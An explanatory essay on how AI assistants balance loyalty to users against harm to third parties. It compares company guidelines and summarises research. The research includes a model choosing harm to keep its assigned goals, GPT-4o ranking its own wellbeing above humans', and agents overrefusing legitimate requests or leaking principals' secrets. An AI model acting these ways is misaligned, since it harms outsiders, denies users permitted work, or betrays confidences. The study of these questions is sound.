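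The exercise is about users with different intentions, but it also works for people outside the conversation. If 1,000 organisers asked for names on their photographs, and each photograph had a one-in-ten chance of exposing someone in hiding, naming everybody would expose about 100 people in hiding. That is easier to take seriously than a 10% risk in a single chat, although the expected harm per request is the same.

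OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) relies more on lines of authority. Models follow OpenAI's rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. When interpreting an instruction, they should consider what third parties would plausibly want, but they may not adopt their own goals, which rules out acting as "an enforcer of laws or morality". If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the assistant can suggest what to say but must never contact the colleague on its own initiative.

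Outsiders get most of their protection from rules about side effects. OpenAI tells the assistant to prefer methods that are easy to undo and cause little disruption to users and non-users. The assistant should also agree with the user on what a task may involve, and ask before taking consequential steps if the instructions are unclear. OpenAI added its principles on side effects and task scope in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Later updates listed there, through August 2026, mainly concern users' mental health, teenagers, unsupported premises and how clearly models describe their limits. None of the listed changes is mainly about third parties.

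The two companies' approaches would often lead to the same behaviour. Posting names is hard to undo, so a model following either document has a reason to leave them out or ask first. The approaches differ when a request is legal, would hurt an outsider, and falls under no specific rule. OpenAI wants the assistant to refuse only when its chain of command requires it, whereas Anthropic wants Claude to avoid actions whose risks clearly outweigh their benefits. OpenAI's approach is easier to predict and depends less on the model's estimate of the harm. Anthropic's can protect people whom the rule-writers forgot, but only if the model estimates the harm well.

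### How models actually weigh other people

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe, so measuring what models do is worthwhile. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) studies situations in which a model can keep its assigned goal only by harming someone. The researchers paired many goals with many harms and asked one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to choose between keeping the goal and avoiding the harm.

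They first gave the model many pairs of goals and many pairs of harms, and asked which goal would be worse to lose and which harm would be more severe. Its answers were consistent enough to place all the goals on one scale and all the harms on another. The order of the goals agreed with 99% of its individual choices, and the order of the harms with 98%. The stakes ran from short delays to 100 deaths.

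Jaipersaud and Creager then used the two scales to predict how strongly the model would lean towards causing a particular harm for the sake of a particular goal. If $G$ is the importance of the goal and $H$ the severity of the harm, the simplest version of their prediction is

$$\text{leaning towards harm}\approx a+b_G\,G-b_H\,H.$$

This sum explained more than half of the variation in cases the researchers had held back for testing. The model was more willing to cause a harm when the goal was more important and less willing when the harm was more severe. That looks more like weighing the harm against the goal than obeying a limit. If the formula held in every case, a sufficiently important goal could outweigh any harm. But the formula leaves a good deal of the variation unexplained, and some of that could come from harms the model treats as special.

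How the researchers presented the choice also affected the model's behavior. Adding a fictional background made the model more likely to refuse, while having it act through a software tool instead of writing an answer made it more likely to cause harm. When it had to discover the conflict by reading a simulated mailbox, it caused harm less often, mostly because it never reached the decision.

This last result affects how to read safety statistics. Suppose an agent causes harm in 5 runs out of 100, refuses in 5 and never reaches a decision in 90. Its harm rate is only 5%, but it chose harm in half of the runs in which it made a choice. A more capable agent with the same values that always found the relevant emails could have a far higher harm rate.

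The study covers one fairly old model, so its numbers may not apply to current ones. It also concerns goals assigned to a model, and those goals aren't necessarily good for the user.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models weigh all outsiders equally. They had models choose between many pairs of outcomes, fitted a utility to each outcome, and used the utilities to calculate exchange rates between lives. By their estimate, GPT-4o's choices implied trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The choices also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Neither weighing everyone equally nor giving extra weight to the worse-off would justify the ten-to-one ratio, since Japan is also a rich country.

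The ratio is less solid than it sounds. The fitted utility of saving $N$ people from country $c$ has the form $a\ln N+b_c$. If $a$ is the same for both countries, the exchange rate between them is

$$e^{(b_{\text{Japan}}-b_{\text{US}})/a}.$$

When a model's choices barely respond to the number of lives, $a$ is small, and even a slight preference for one country produces a huge ratio. If $a$ is 0.1, a difference of 0.23 is enough for a ratio of ten to one. So the figure may partly reflect insensitivity to the number of lives. That would be a serious fault in a system that allocates ambulances, but it is different from valuing American lives less.

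Later work also gives reason to doubt that such answers reveal fixed values. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that small changes in how a question is presented can greatly change the preferences models express. And GPT-4o is an old model, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026. The results are a good reason to take any system that chooses between groups of people and test it on the decisions it will really face, but they are not a reliable guide to what those tests would find.

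### The case for loyalty to the user

An assistant that always weighed everyone equally would be strange. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) give the example of an agent selling a used car. The seller is asking $15,000, would accept $12,000, and has told the agent to keep that minimum secret. The buyer asks the agent for the lowest price the seller would take.

Every extra dollar for the seller is a dollar less for the buyer, so a seller's agent that weighted their money equally would have no reason to seek a higher price. With distributional weights, it would give poorer buyers a discount. Sellers would stop using such an agent, and buyers would learn to claim they were poor. Anthropic more sensibly asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing its interests.

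Loyalty to the user is easiest to defend when the other person can look after himself. The buyer can bring his own agent, get the car inspected or walk away. The nurse and the former classmate can't do any of this, because they don't know that anyone is making a decision about them. The argument for loyalty in a negotiation therefore doesn't justify ignoring absent people.

The law on human agents makes a similar distinction. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which summarises US law, agents must act loyally for their principal's benefit and follow lawful instructions. But an agent who wrongfully injures someone is liable even if the principal authorised the act. The comparison with AI is imperfect because nobody can sue a language model, so the threat of liability can affect its behaviour only through the people who build and use it.

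Trying too hard to protect people also causes problems. Li and Shi ran 13 models through 36 situations in which an agent represents one person while talking to another. Nine models failed in less than 20% of runs. Three failed in more than half, almost always because they refused reasonable requests from the person they represented. Those three refused such requests in 67% of runs and leaked secrets in 3%, compared with 14% and 12% for the nine. Both remedies Li and Shi tried, written loyalty rules and extra training, reduced one kind of failure but increased the other.

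Li works for Pine AI, whose agents negotiate on behalf of customers. The benchmark mainly measures loyalty and doesn't show whether the other side got a fair deal. However, one group of tasks tests whether agents protect outsiders. For instance, an agent representing a witness shouldn't name the other people who saw an incident.

Askell and Carlsmith consider overcaution as real a risk as harm. Their examples of overcaution include refusing because of very unlikely harms, moralising, and asking more questions than a simple task requires. They suggest imagining two newspaper stories, one about harm done by AI assistants and one about preachy, paternalistic assistants, and trying to appear in neither.

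Paternalism can hurt outsiders too. Suppose a man wants to invite his cousin, who is on dialysis, on a walking holiday. If an assistant advised against it to spare the cousin the embarrassment of saying no, it would be making the cousin's decision. It would probably also be wrong about how the cousin feels, because healthy people tend to overestimate how unhappy dialysis makes patients.

An AI usually has weak grounds for overriding a user on someone else's behalf. Anthropic discusses a case in which Claude, during a task, finds evidence that a business is committing a huge fraud. Claude may not know about an innocent explanation or an investigation already under way. It often can't check the evidence or consult a colleague, and someone may have planted the evidence to provoke it. Because Claude works at scale, it can also repeat one mistake across many conversations.

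Even a fairly accurate model would raise mostly false alarms if serious harm is rare. Suppose 1 request in 100 would seriously hurt an outsider, and the model flags 90% of these and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 requests, it flags 9 harmful ones and 99 harmless ones. If it refused every request it flagged, 11 out of 12 refusals would be wrong. This is a strong argument against refusing on a suspicion, but a much weaker one against mentioning the concern to the user.

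### Responses short of refusal

Most of these objections are to refusing or interfering, and an assistant has gentler options. The conference organiser, for example, wants her agent to email two hundred strangers. The agent could respond in several ways:

| Response | What the agent does | Cost if the worry is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Mention the effect | Points out that 200 people will have to read and answer the email | A few seconds of reading |
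| Ask | Asks whether to start with the 20 most suitable speakers | An interruption |
| Choose a gentler means | Sends 20 emails at a time and stops when enough people accept | A slower search |
| Do part of the task | Leaves out people who have asked not to get such emails, and tells her so | A few missing speakers |
| Refuse | Sends nothing and explains why | The whole task |

The mild responses at the top make sense even when the agent thinks harm is unlikely. Refusal makes sense when the harm is serious and fairly likely, and nothing milder would prevent it. If an agent won't do all of a task, Anthropic wants it to be open about that instead of quietly doing the job badly. The user can then get help elsewhere or explain what the agent has misunderstood.

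The class photograph shows how much a question can be worth. Suppose the agent asks the organiser whether anyone in the picture might not want to be found, and the interruption costs her 0.5. If she always knows the answer, the agent can post the names when it is safe and leave them out when it isn't. Under the average version of the formula, the expected score is

$$0.9\times 18+0.1\times 11-0.5=16.8,$$

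which is much better than the 13.2 for posting the names without asking or the 11 for leaving them out.

She might not know, of course. If she would know about the danger only half the time, and the agent posts the names unless she warns it, the score is

$$0.9\times 18+0.05\times 11+0.05\times(-30)-0.5=14.75.$$

Asking is still the best option, including under the no-credit version, where it scores about 12 against 11 for leaving the names out. Only the worst-case version would still forbid posting the names after a reassuring answer, because the organiser could be wrong. So people who disagree about whether to post the names without asking can often agree that the agent should ask first.

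An agent can't ask about everything, though. OpenAI warns that people who have to confirm every trivial step may get used to approving whatever appears. An agent should save its questions for effects that are serious or hard to undo, and for facts that the user is likely to know. The organiser may well have heard about a classmate's violent partner, but a driver doesn't know who is asleep on the next street. Rather than ask the driver, the navigation app would do better to choose a gentler method, such as adding the 1.7 minutes to the street's travel time.

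The gentlest way to publicise the reunion may be to let each classmate decide whether to be named. With the organiser's permission, the agent could write to them privately and name only those who agree. This would take a few more days, and some people would never reply. But nobody would have to guess what a classmate wants, and a classmate who is in hiding could ignore the message.
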